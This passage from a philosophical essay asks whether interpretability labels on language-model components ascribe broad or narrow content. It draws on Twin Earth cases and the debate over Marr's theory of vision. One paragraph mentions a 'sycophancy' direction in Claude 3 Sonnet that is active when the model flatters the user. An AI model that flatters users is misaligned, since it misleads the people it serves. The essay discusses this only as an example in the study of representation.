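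Broad content does not usually change as soon as the environment does, so it would probably stay the same even if the corpus counted as BERT's environment during the test and E had therefore changed. On Putnam's account, a visitor from Earth who calls the liquid on Twin Earth "water" is making a mistake. Reading a set of test sentences is more like such a visit than like growing up there, and it does not change BERT's weights. If content did change with every corpus, the labels "song meanings" and "dated events" could each be correct while BERT was reading the corpus in question, and it would be hard to say what the "illusion" in the paper's title was.

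Heap and colleagues' experiment also cannot isolate what content depends on, because replacing a trained network with a random one changes both its weights and its history. But it shows that label scores miss differences that may matter to a theory of content. Some anti-individualists hold that a state represents something only if training or evolution gave it the function of doing so. On that view, the "Stark" component represents nothing, because no training shaped the network it belongs to. An individualist could say that it has a narrow content associated with responding to "Stark". A fuzzing test can't help decide between these views, because it measures only whether the label predicts the component's activity.

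### How each side can read the results

An individualist can say that a component has a single response profile, its activation on every possible input, and that each corpus is a sample from it. The network's weights fix the whole profile. On this reading, the three labels for neuron 221 are partial descriptions of one internal disposition, and the remedy is to sample more widely. If component 7223 responds to both bacteria and computer viruses, its label should cover both. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly propose that it captures a broader concept of "virus" or "infection".

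Most possible strings are gibberish that nobody will ever write, but a component has some activation on those too, so a description of its activations on all strings would probably be too long to use as a label. The individualist has to restrict the label to some range of text. The natural choice is text that people produce, which seems to make the label depend on the environment again. She can reply that the restriction only states the conditions of measurement. Similarly, we can use a figure for a car's fuel consumption on ordinary roads without thinking that roads determine what kind of engine the car has.

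An anti-individualist can argue that only a component's responses to ordinary text determine what it represents, because it acquired its role by responding to such text in training. Its activity on unfamiliar text may be a mistake, like a smoke alarm going off because of steam. On this view, a label can accurately describe a component's behaviour on a corpus and still be wrong about what the component represents.

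This raises the question of which environment is normal. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and a large collection of novels, so an anti-individualist could set aside the Quora questions as outside its normal environment. But neuron 221 responded to dated events in the Wikipedia passages and to people taking things out of pockets in the novels, and both kinds of text were normal for BERT. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, likewise contains both medical papers and code. To reach a single label, the anti-individualist would also need to know, for example, which of the component's responses helped the network predict words and so survived training.

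Individualists and anti-individualists can both accept every measurement in these studies and follow Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test a label on several corpora. They would disagree about a network that somehow ended up with the same weights as Pythia after training only on medical text. The individualist would give component 7223 the same label in both networks, one that covers bacteria and computer viruses. The anti-individualist could label it "pathogens" in the medical network and count its response to computer viruses as an error.

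## Deciding whether a label ascribes broad content

When a researcher labels a component "pathogens", the word refers to things that cause disease because English speakers use it that way, and it would refer to the same things whatever she attached it to. What the component represents, if anything, is a separate question. Some old thermometers have the word "fever" beside the 38-degree mark. The word refers to a condition of the body, but the height of the mercury represents a temperature, and the mercury would reach the same mark in a cup of water at that temperature.

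People use the same words for what a label refers to and the content it ascribes, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher on Earth receives a copy of the model from Twin Earth without knowing where it came from. She finds a direction that is active on text about a famous red bridge and labels it "Golden Gate Bridge". Her words refer to the bridge in San Francisco, because she learned them on Earth, but the text that shaped the direction was about the bridge on Twin Earth. If the direction's content depends on that text, her label is wrong, even though she used the words correctly. Otherwise, the model's origin doesn't affect whether the label is correct.

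### The twin-text case

In one thought experiment, a language model is trained only on text from before 1750, when nobody knew the chemistry of water. Writers on Twin Earth happen to have produced the same text, token for token, but about XYZ, the liquid that fills their lakes.

Let C be the training text as a sequence of tokens, r the random numbers that the training uses, and T the training procedure. The model's weights are then

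W = T(C, r)

If the developers on both planets use the same r and T, they get the same weights, and every test on those weights gives the same results. But the text has a different origin on each planet. On Earth, people drank H₂O from rivers and wells and then wrote about it, whereas on Twin Earth they drank XYZ.

Suppose researchers on both planets find a component that is active on text about rain, rivers and thirst, and label it "water". There are at least five ways to understand the label.

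| What the label "water" does | On Earth | On Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribes broad content | The component represents H₂O | The component represents XYZ |
| Ascribes proximal content | It represents certain strings | It represents the same strings |
| Ascribes narrow content | It represents the clear liquid around here, whatever that is | The same |
| Names the component | The label makes no claim about content | The same |
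| Reports a correlation | The component need not represent anything | The same |

The two components have different contents only on the broad reading. No measurement can show whether that reading is right, so the choice between readings has to be based on arguments about what content is.

### Harding's criteria

A researcher who asks what content a component has also needs a reason to think it has any. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property of its inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

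To test for information, the researcher trains a probe, which is a classifier that tries to read the property from the activations. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after seeing them. A probe's expected error, on the scale Harding uses, is at least H(Z | h). Suppose half of the sentences have a plural subject, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

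To test whether the network uses information about this property, the researcher alters the activations so that probes can extract less information about it but just as much about others. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers process the activations, so Harding requires the change to affect every successful probe that might plausibly resemble those layers.

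In one of her invented examples of misrepresentation, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could alter the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, that would be evidence that the original activations had misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the misrepresentation criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for identifying beliefs, because a test of use already involves switching what the model represents as true.

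Harding's tests would give the same results in both halves of the twin-text case. Let Z be the property of being about H₂O, and Z* the property of being about XYZ. The sentence "The well has run dry" has Z on Earth and Z* on Twin Earth. Researchers on the two planets would therefore sort the sentences in the same way, train the same probe and see the same effects when they altered the activations. The component either meets the criteria for Z on Earth and for Z* on Twin Earth, or fails them on both planets.

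Harding's criteria leave open whether the inputs, and so perhaps the component, are about H₂O, XYZ or only words. This is not a fault, because she had in mind properties such as a word's part of speech and offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories of content can develop differently. Researchers can still use them to gather evidence that a component represents something, and to show that a label makes wrong predictions.

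### Content from the history of the text

The case for broad content starts with the origin of the training data. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives loan applicants credit scores. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same initial network might have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever argue that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its training history. Their view is a form of externalism, which holds that content depends partly on the world outside the system, but they think existing versions are too closely modelled on human beings.

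Lucie also asks about the output of a single neuron in the middle of the network. The bank tells her that this number means nothing by itself and that only the whole network assesses her. So one could accept that SmartCredit's final score has broad content and still deny that any component of the network does.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to language models. They describe ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student who has just read a short, mistaken article, sends a friend the same sentence. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has no substantive true beliefs about Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano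 because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

A language model could get the word from the same article. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because people have a history of using those words to refer to them. They say this history can be enough even if the model has no access to it and receives only strings, whose form doesn't determine what they refer to. To make this more plausible, they imagine a man, Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to hold normal conversations by text, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano.

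The argument requires the model to belong to the community whose words it uses. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that membership requires an intention. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker who borrows a word's referent from other people must intend to use the word as they do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary but point out that it can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer to things without being able to think clearly about reference. They leave open whether language models can have even this simple intention.

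Mandelkern and Linzen write about the words a model produces, whereas a label describes something inside the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a way to get from one to the other. It discusses a network whose task includes working out whether two of its inputs are the same. An internal component can represent their sameness because of its role in the calculation, but only given assumptions about what the inputs and outputs represent. If the inputs represent faces, for example, the component might represent that two faces have the same expression. Similarly, if "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth model's inputs and outputs, then a component that connects "rain" and "thirst" with "water" might represent H₂O, and its duplicate on Twin Earth might represent XYZ.

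Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the historical argument more directly to internal states. According to the summary of their view in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), causal and historical relations can connect the internal states of some text-only models to the world, whether or not those models understand language.

One drawback of the broad reading is that content may be indeterminate. If half of the training text came from each planet, the "water" component might represent both liquids, or neither in particular. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once and that its words may therefore be indeterminate, but they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

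Another problem for the broad reading is that if a model had the same weights as a trained model by chance, its "water" component would represent nothing, because no text shaped it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a similar problem for theories that derive content from evolution, and suggests that a system without the right history could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. A model with fixed weights would not learn in this way, so a defender of the broad reading would have to accept that two models can be equally useful even though only one represents anything.

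### Strings or the world

The components of a model that has received only text may represent only text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a well-known argument for this view by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one islander in place of the other. It can respond sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal to them. Bender and Koller think a text-only model is in the same position.

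One reply is that text carries information about the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Williams sees a serious difficulty with this, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

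Williams considers structural correspondence as a different basis for content. A map represents a coastline partly because the distances on the paper match the distances on the ground. In the same way, relations among a model's activations might match relations among things in the world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that BERT and two similar models produced for colour words with a standard map of how alike colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

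A structural match is not enough by itself, because almost any structure will match something. The colour result might also be a side effect of how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy". Those patterns of use reflect how the colours look, so a model that had learned only the patterns would match the colours too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that different models can arrange their activations similarly without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs.

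Williams therefore requires the model to use the correspondence. Its later processing must depend on the relations among its activations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things they supposedly represent. Some evidence suggests that models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that adding a certain vector to a model's activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and could also turn "China" into "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

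The other condition depends on what counts as success. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard, so a model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but right about what people write. Williams looks at the model's training to decide which of the two it has the task of getting right. Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for probable text, whether or not the text is true. Many developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer an answer because it is true. Such a model can therefore have the task of getting facts right.

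A model trained only to predict text could still represent facts because they help it predict. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes testing for this by adjusting a layer's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together. The two can differ where a country's best-known city isn't its capital, as with Sydney in Australia or Lagos in Nigeria. If matching the real capitals improved the model's performance more, this would suggest that the model uses a representation of capitals and not just of word pairs.

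As far as Williams reports, nobody has yet done the full comparison. In 2023, Chen, Gan and colleagues altered two models' activations for city names so that the activations matched the cities' real coordinates less closely. The models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. But the researchers did not test the rival match, between the activations and word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

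The bridge direction is also active on mentions of the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the string reading, on which the direction represents the words "Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that predicting text well pushes a model to treat such different inputs as presentations of one thing. Someone who favours proximal content can still say that the direction represents a long list of strings and images, but it is hard to explain why these inputs belong on one list without mentioning the bridge.

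However, this evidence bears on whether a component represents strings or a thing in the world, not on which thing it represents. Williams's experiment works only where two structures differ, and nothing in the twin text distinguishes H₂O from XYZ. A change that made the activations match facts about one liquid would also make them match the corresponding facts about the other. The experiment might therefore show that the "water" component represents a liquid, but only the model's history or surroundings could make it represent H₂O rather than XYZ.

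Proximal content may not be strictly narrow either. A language model receives numbers, and a table called a tokenizer pairs each number with a piece of text. With a different table, the number for "water" could stand for a musical chord, and the component that used to respond to "water" would respond to that chord. If the tokenizer is part of the system, changing the table is an internal change. If it isn't, even the claim that a component represents the string "water" depends on something outside the network, though not on water itself.

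### A description in place of a name

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) considers externalism, the view that the contents of states such as beliefs and goals depend on the environment. If externalism is true of a model, researchers could know everything about its computations and still not know what it believes or aims at. The paper describes three ways to deal with this problem.

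- Researchers can include facts about the environment in what they use to interpret the model. They may not know in advance which facts matter, however, and some of those facts may be unknown.
- They can restrict themselves to narrow content. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have narrow content as well as broad content, and he thinks that narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
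- They can use environmental facts when these are available and relatively narrow descriptions when they aren't. For example, they could replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here", usually without losing much of the explanation.

We can think of this narrow content as a rule, f, that takes an environment and gives the thing represented:

f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The two "water" components share the rule, but it gives each a different broad content. The rule is also what a researcher needs to predict the models' behaviour. Both models will generate text saying that water quenches thirst and falls as rain, and a single description explains why. This is the best argument for the narrow reading, along with the practical advantage that a researcher can apply it without tracing where the training text came from.

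The phrase "around here" in the description needs care for a language model. Oscar can use it to pick out the lakes near him, but a model may run in several data centres at once, and the clear liquid nearest to it may be coolant. For a text-trained model, "here" presumably has to mean wherever the writers of its training text lived. Other words in the description may also depend on the environment for their meaning. If "liquid" does, the description is not completely narrow, which may be why Chalmers calls such contents only "relatively narrow".

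Luke's mistake about Peano raises a harder problem. If a model learns about Peano only from articles that credit him with Gödel's proof, and a researcher replaces the label "Peano" with "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the new description fits Gödel instead. "The man whom these articles call 'Peano'" would be safer because it fits the right person, but it mentions the articles and the name, so it brings narrow content closer to a claim about text.

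### Labels as names

A researcher may use a label only as a convenient way to say which component she means. Kripke distinguished between using a description to fix what a name refers to and using it to give the name's meaning. One of his examples is Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from disturbances in other planets' orbits before anyone had identified it through a telescope. He could use the description "the planet that causes these disturbances" to fix what "Neptune" referred to. But the name doesn't mean the same as the description, because Neptune would still have been Neptune if it had been knocked off course long ago and never disturbed anything.

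A researcher could introduce a label in the same way, using the description "the direction whose strongest activations in this dataset are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge" to pick out direction 31,164,353. "The Golden Gate Bridge direction" could then serve as its name, as "Neptune" does for the planet. Researchers on Earth and Twin Earth would have nothing to disagree about, because they would be using similar names for similar directions.

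Reading labels as names explains why researchers often tolerate labels that fit badly, since a name doesn't have to be accurate. Greenland is mostly ice, and nobody thinks this refutes its name. But Ronge and colleagues treated the activity on "coffins" as a problem for the label "references to coffee", and Templeton and colleagues counted the effect of steering as evidence for their labels, which would make no sense if the labels were only names. A label can start as a name, but a researcher who uses it to predict what the component will do is also using it as a description.

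### Descriptions without content

Some descriptions don't ascribe content. One direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The direction might therefore help make the model flatter people without representing flattery. The label would then describe the model's behaviour, as "irritable" describes a person's temper.

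Perhaps "water" should be read in a similar way, as a report that the component tends to be active on certain text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give an example of information without representation. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but it doesn't follow that the pond represents the word. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can carry a lot of information about something in its environment even though none of its states represents it.

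Nothing in the pond uses the ripples to do a task, so the ripples fail Harding's test for use. The bridge direction is more plausibly a representation, because steering with it changes what the model writes about. A sceptic could accept this and say that the direction causes certain words, and that calling it a representation adds nothing. She would then need another way to explain errors. A smoke alarm that responds to steam is making a mistake only if it represents smoke. In Harding's account, too, misrepresentation is meant to explain some of a model's failures, and a correlation alone cannot provide that explanation.

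### A test for labels

A researcher can tell which reading of a label she is using by asking what would make her withdraw it. Suppose a company has promised to suppress what its model has learned about a dentist called Maria Lopez. A researcher finds a component that is active on text about a dentist of that name with two sons, and she labels it "Maria Lopez". She then learns that all of this text came from posts about a different Maria Lopez, also a dentist with two sons. The component still responds to the same strings, and suppressing it still has the same effects.

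If she withdraws the label because it names the wrong woman, she was using it to ascribe broad content, but not if she keeps it because the component responds just as she said it did. The table shows whether this discovery and two others would each give her a reason to withdraw the label.

| Discovery about the component | Broad content | Narrow or proximal content | Name only | Correlation only |
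|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training text was about someone else | Yes | No | No | No |
| It is just as active on unrelated text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has no effect on the model's output | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last row assumes that a component must affect the output to represent anything, as Harding's criterion of use implies. To separate narrow from proximal content, the researcher can ask whether she would keep the label if the component turned out to track only the words "Maria Lopez" and not the person they name.

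The discovery has to be about where the text came from, not something that happened after training, because broad content does not usually change as soon as the environment does. The researcher also has to imagine that the component's responses stay the same, since unexpected responses would count against the label whether it ascribed broad or narrow content.

The same researcher may decide that some labels ascribe broad content and others do not. For "Arabic script", she can check the tokens without knowing who wrote them. For "Maria Lopez", it matters whom the training text was about, because the company made its promise to a particular woman. If the text was about another woman with the same name, the researcher has to look for another component.

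## Deciding whether the explanation is individualist

A label such as "Maria Lopez" can ascribe broad content, but using it makes an explanation anti-individualist only if the explanation also sorts components by the content it ascribes to them. Philosophers argued for years over whether a science can ascribe broad content to components without sorting them by it. Their main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which, like interpretability, described internal processes using words for things in the outside world.

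### Marr's "edges"

The neuroscientist Marr set out the theory in his book *Vision* (1982). The theory explains how the visual system turns flat images on the retinas into a description of solid objects through a series of calculations. For each calculation, Marr distinguished the function that the system computes, the procedure it uses, and the nerve cells that carry out the procedure.

One of the earliest calculations finds places where the brightness of the image changes suddenly. If I(x, y) is the brightness at each point, Marr's description of what the retina computes is

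∇²G * I(x, y)

G blurs the image slightly, ∇² compares the brightness at a point with the brightness around it, and the asterisk means that the retina applies this filter everywhere. For example, a row of six points might have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each of the four middle points, the filter without the blur adds the brightness of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, which change sign exactly where the brightness jumps.

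The system builds a sketch of the image from such changes, and Marr called the sketch's elements "edges", "bars", "blobs" and "terminations". As Egan (1992) points out in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Marr warned that a single element does not reliably correspond to anything like the boundary of an object, even though the word "edge" suggests something like the edge of a table.

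Later stages do concern objects, and they rely on what Marr called natural constraints, which are general facts about the environment that make the calculations give correct results. For example, Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to work out how the points are arranged in space, provided that they belong to a rigid body and do not all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats everything as rigid will usually be right in our world, but the same calculations would usually give wrong results in a world where most things changed shape as they moved.

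### Cracks and shadows

In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that Marr's theory is anti-individualist. Egan reconstructs his argument in seven steps, which we can shorten to five:

1. Marr's theory describes visual states by what they represent.
2. What a visual state represents depends on what normally causes it.
3. Different things could have caused exactly the same events in a person's eyes and brain.
4. So two people could be physical duplicates although their visual states represent different things.
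5. The theory sorts some visual states by what they represent, so it puts the duplicates' states in different classes.

Burge's example involves thin shadows and equally thin cracks. In our world, such a shadow normally produces a certain visual state in a person who looks at it. Occasionally a crack produces the same state, and she mistakes the crack for a shadow. In another world, the laws of optics are different, there are no such shadows, and cracks normally produce the state. Her duplicate there has had the same retinal images and brain activity all her life. Burge held that when both look at a crack, the duplicate correctly sees it as a crack and the person in our world wrongly sees it as a shadow, even though they are in the same physical state.

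The reason to accept this is that Marr wanted to explain how vision succeeds. If the state represented shadows in both worlds, the duplicate would be wrong nearly every time, even though her eyes serve her as well as ours serve us. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, replies that Marr's theory describes the typical human visual system, so an unlucky individual's visual states could still be mostly wrong. That reply works for one person stranded in the wrong world, but it is less convincing for a whole population that evolved among cracks.

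The example also requires cracks in the other world to fit into every later stage of visual processing as neatly as shadows do in ours, as Morton (1993) notes in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*. He finds such cases hard to imagine, though not impossible. The twin-text case for language models avoids this difficulty because both networks receive the same tokens, so it does not require different laws of optics.

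Burge later rested his position on a more general argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2010 he held that states representing the environment depend partly on causal relations between the individual and that environment. He also limited which states count as representations. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) describes the earliest products of vision as states that correlate with features of the environment, and have the function of doing so, but cannot be accurate or inaccurate. By that standard, a component that only responds to the token "coff" may represent nothing and so have no broad content.

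### Segal's shared content

Gabriel Segal agreed that Marr's theory sorts visual states by content but denied that the content differs between the two worlds. He proposed that in both worlds the state represents a "crackdow", his term for anything that is either a thin crack or a thin shadow. Neither person can tell such cracks from such shadows by looking, and later visual processing treats them the same way. On this view, the person in our world who looks at a crack has an accurate visual state, but the belief she then forms is mistaken.

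Egan objected that cracks and shadows are only two of the possible causes. In some other world the normal cause might be a hair or a pencil line, so the shared content would have to include every possible cause of the same image. These causes might have nothing in common except the image. If so, we could describe the state by a property of the image and leave content out of the theory.

Segal's proposal does better if the possible causes have something else in common, such as being thin dark marks on a surface, and the same is true of labels. "The clear liquid around here" covers H₂O and XYZ without listing them, and a researcher can learn from it what to expect from the component. A label that had to read "bacteria, or computer viruses, or assembly language" would be little more useful than a list of the strings.

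### Broad content that does not sort

Burge and Segal both assumed that a theory that ascribes content to states also sorts them by that content. Egan rejected this assumption. She held that Marr's theory is "both individualistic and externalist", because it ascribes broad content to states but does not sort them by it.

Egan separates two mappings. A realization function groups a system's physical states into symbols, such as the 0s and 1s of a computer. An interpretation function then pairs the symbols with things they can stand for, such as numbers or surfaces. In her view, Marr's theory sorts states by the realization function alone. The same symbols might also fit another subject. Her joking example is a visual system that turns out to be calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets. This would not refute the theory that it is a visual system.

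Egan uses an example from the philosopher Martin Davies. In it, a part of one creature's visual system, the "visex", works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. Another creature has a physically identical part, the "audex", in its auditory system, where it works out a property of sounds. If we swapped the two parts, both creatures would carry on exactly as before. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex perform the same computation, although the visex has contents about depth and the audex has contents about sound.

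The interpretation still has a purpose. Egan compares it to James Clerk Maxwell's use of liquid flowing through tubes to help people understand Michael Faraday's lines of force, although content does something the liquid did not. A theory of vision has to explain how we see, and a formula for filtering an array of numbers does not do so until someone says the numbers stand for light and the results for surfaces.

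Morton thinks this gives content too small a role. He argues that the top level of Marr's theory has to show that a calculation gives true information about the scene, which requires saying what the states stand for. He seems right about Marr's aims, but he and Egan disagree partly about how much to count as "the theory". They agree that an explanation of successful vision needs the interpretation and that the nerve cells do not respond to it.

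Morton adds a rule about how interpretations may vary. Let c be a physical state, P(c) the state that follows it, I the interpretation, and F the function that the system computes. The interpretation has to satisfy

I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

Interpreting the state and then applying the function must give the same result as letting the system run and then interpreting the resulting state. Facts about the environment can justify using one interpretation for our world and another for the world of cracks, but within a single theory, the same physical state must always get the same interpretation. Otherwise we could say that the state represents a crack whenever a crack causes it and a shadow whenever a shadow does, so the system would never be wrong and we would have explained nothing.

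This rule applies to labels. Suppose a model answers "Austin" whenever people ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, even when they mean Dallas, Oregon. A researcher who labels the same pattern of activity "Dallas, Texas" for some users and "Dallas, Oregon" for others can make the model's understanding of the question look perfect. She needs a difference in the activations before she can use two labels. In *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, Morton makes the general point that we can explain misperception only if a state keeps its content when its normal cause is absent.

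### Two computations in one device

Egan's position requires that we can identify a computation without considering content. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, argues that we sometimes can't, using a simple electronic device as an example. The device has two gates. Each receives the same two voltages between 0 and 10 and emits a voltage in the same range. To read the device as handling 0s and 1s, we have to choose a cut-off and count voltages below it as 0 and voltages above it as 1.

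| Inputs (volts) | First gate emits | Second gate emits | Output digits, cut-off at 5 | Output digits, cut-off at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Below 2.5 | Below 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the cut-off at 5 volts, the device adds. Its outputs are the binary numerals for zero, one and two, which are the sums of 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 1. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, both gates give a 1 if at least one input is a 1, so the device computes "or" twice instead of adding.

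Nothing inside the device makes one cut-off correct. Shagrir argues that a theory of cognition nonetheless describes only the computation relevant to the task under study. If the task is to add numbers, that computation is the one with the cut-off at 5. What the states stand for therefore helps to determine which computation the theory ascribes to the device. If content is also broad, the way the theory sorts computations is partly broad too.

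Shagrir rejects the view that the full table of voltages is the real computation and both readings are summaries of it, on the grounds that no two brains match in such detail. A science limited to the full description therefore could not generalise from one person to another. The same problem arises in interpretability, where the view is tempting because researchers know every weight and can calculate the exact output for any input. Two models trained separately have different weights, and researchers can say that both "have a Texas component" only under a coarser description that ignores many of the differences.

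Shagrir accepts that content can change without changing the computation. If the states stood for colours instead of numbers but were grouped the same way, he would agree with Egan that the computation was the same. He therefore has no reason to say that the "water" components on Earth and Twin Earth compute different things, since H₂O and XYZ have exactly parallel places in the two sets of texts. His argument matters where two environments would group the same activations differently. In a comment on Egan's later book, Shagrir writes that she has not yet said how her view handles such cases.

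### What the method can prove

The dispute suggests four things to examine in an interpretability study: its method, what it explains, how it sorts components, and what its labels are used for. The method is the easiest to identify but gives the weakest evidence of whether the explanation is individualist.

Ablation, patching and steering all change the inside of a network, so they establish causal claims that hold equally for an internal duplicate in any environment. Burge could accept this part of the explanation. He wrote that "causation is local" and added that the way we sort states may still depend on the environment.

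Internal methods are also compatible with external categories. A researcher could ablate a component and still classify it by the training text that shaped it, just as a geologist can study a rock under a microscope and classify it by its origin.

An explanation's use of facts about the environment is also weak evidence that it is not individualist. Francescotti distinguishes using such facts to find out what a state represents from making the state's type depend on them. He imagines psychologists who are studying an unfamiliar animal and believe that the brain alone fixes the content of visual states. They still have to find out whether the animal can tell a shadow from an edge and whether it sees in depth. Facts about the animal's surroundings will guide their theory and even appear in it, but identical brains will still have the same content under that theory. Lindsey and colleagues may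 have used geography in the same way when they designed the Dallas experiment.

### What the thing explained can prove

An explanation of why the model produced the token "Austin" is about a string, while an explanation of how it named the right capital is also about a place. The second explanation seems to require components that are connected with the place. Many anti-individualists have argued similarly that, because the visual system locates objects in an animal's surroundings, we should classify its states by their relations to those surroundings.

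Egan's story against Jerry Fodor's argument from causal powers shows what is wrong with this inference. A company makes an answering machine for single people that plays the message "I love you. Please leave a message." It then sells a physically identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel. The two machines make the same sound but give different messages because they are in different places, so we don't need to class the machines differently to explain why the messages differ.

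We can explain the correct answer about Dallas in the same way, by combining three facts:

- Given the prompt, the network outputs the string "Austin".
- In the language of the prompt, that string names a certain city.
- The city is the capital of the state that contains the Dallas the user meant.

Only the first fact is about the network. Together the facts entail that the answer is right, and none of them involves sorting components by their environment. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected to this style of explanation, arguing that states described without content cannot explain states that have content. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, answers that the explanation has two parts. The formal theory describes what the device does in any environment, and the interpretation connects this with the task in a particular environment.

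The model's reliability about capitals is harder to explain. On an imagined third planet, the same training text is a vast series of novels, and Texas does not exist. A model trained there has the same weights and also answers "Austin", but it names no real capital. To explain the difference, we have to say that people on Earth wrote much of their text about real places and mostly got the capitals right. This fact plays the role of a natural constraint in Marr's theory. Egan would add that we can see why the mechanism succeeds on Earth and fails on the third planet only because we have classed it as the same mechanism in both places.

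Burge could reply that the classification leaves out the component's history. On Earth, the component passes on something people learned about Texas, whereas on the other planet it passes on something somebody made up. That is a good reason to mention history when explaining reliability. It is a reason to classify components by history only if doing so explains something that the history and the shared mechanism together do not.

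Some philosophers of science think explaining a mechanism always requires looking beyond it. William Bechtel recommends looking down at a mechanism's parts, around at how they are organised, and up at the setting it works in. Someone who knows every valve of the heart but has never heard of blood vessels doesn't understand what a heart does. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook have argued that AI researchers should adopt the life sciences' methods for finding out how a complex system works as a whole, instead of explaining it piece by piece.

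For a single component, looking up mostly means looking at the rest of the network. Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" at two positions in the prompt, but swapping in "California" produced the new capital at only one of them. The components at the two positions play different roles, so it makes sense to describe them differently. Egan's treatment of the visex and the audex implies that she would disagree if the components were physically identical. But both roles depend on the network's own weights, so an internal duplicate of the network would have them too. Describing components by role is therefore still individualist at the level of the whole network.

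Looking up from the whole network means considering users, search tools and the places that text describes. An explanation of what the model does for its users has to mention some of these. Whether the explanation is anti-individualist again depends on whether these external things also determine which components belong together.

### How researchers match components

Individualism is a view about how to sort states into kinds, so an explanation is individualist if it always counts internal duplicates in different worlds as having the same kind of component. Interpretability researchers often have to say whether two models share a "feature", and the rule they use for real models can also be applied to imaginary models on Twin Earth.

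The most common rule for pairing components across two models is to run both models on the same text and compare activations. Researchers use the same correlation that OpenAI used to score labels, but with the second model's activations in place of the simulated ones. They then pair each component in one model with the component in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. Michael Lan and colleagues, for example, paired the sparse autoencoder components of different language models this way before comparing the components' arrangement in each model.

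The "water" component in the Earth model and its counterpart on Twin Earth have the same activation on every token, so their correlation is exactly 1. The rule counts the two as the same "feature" whether the text was about H₂O or XYZ, so it is individualist.

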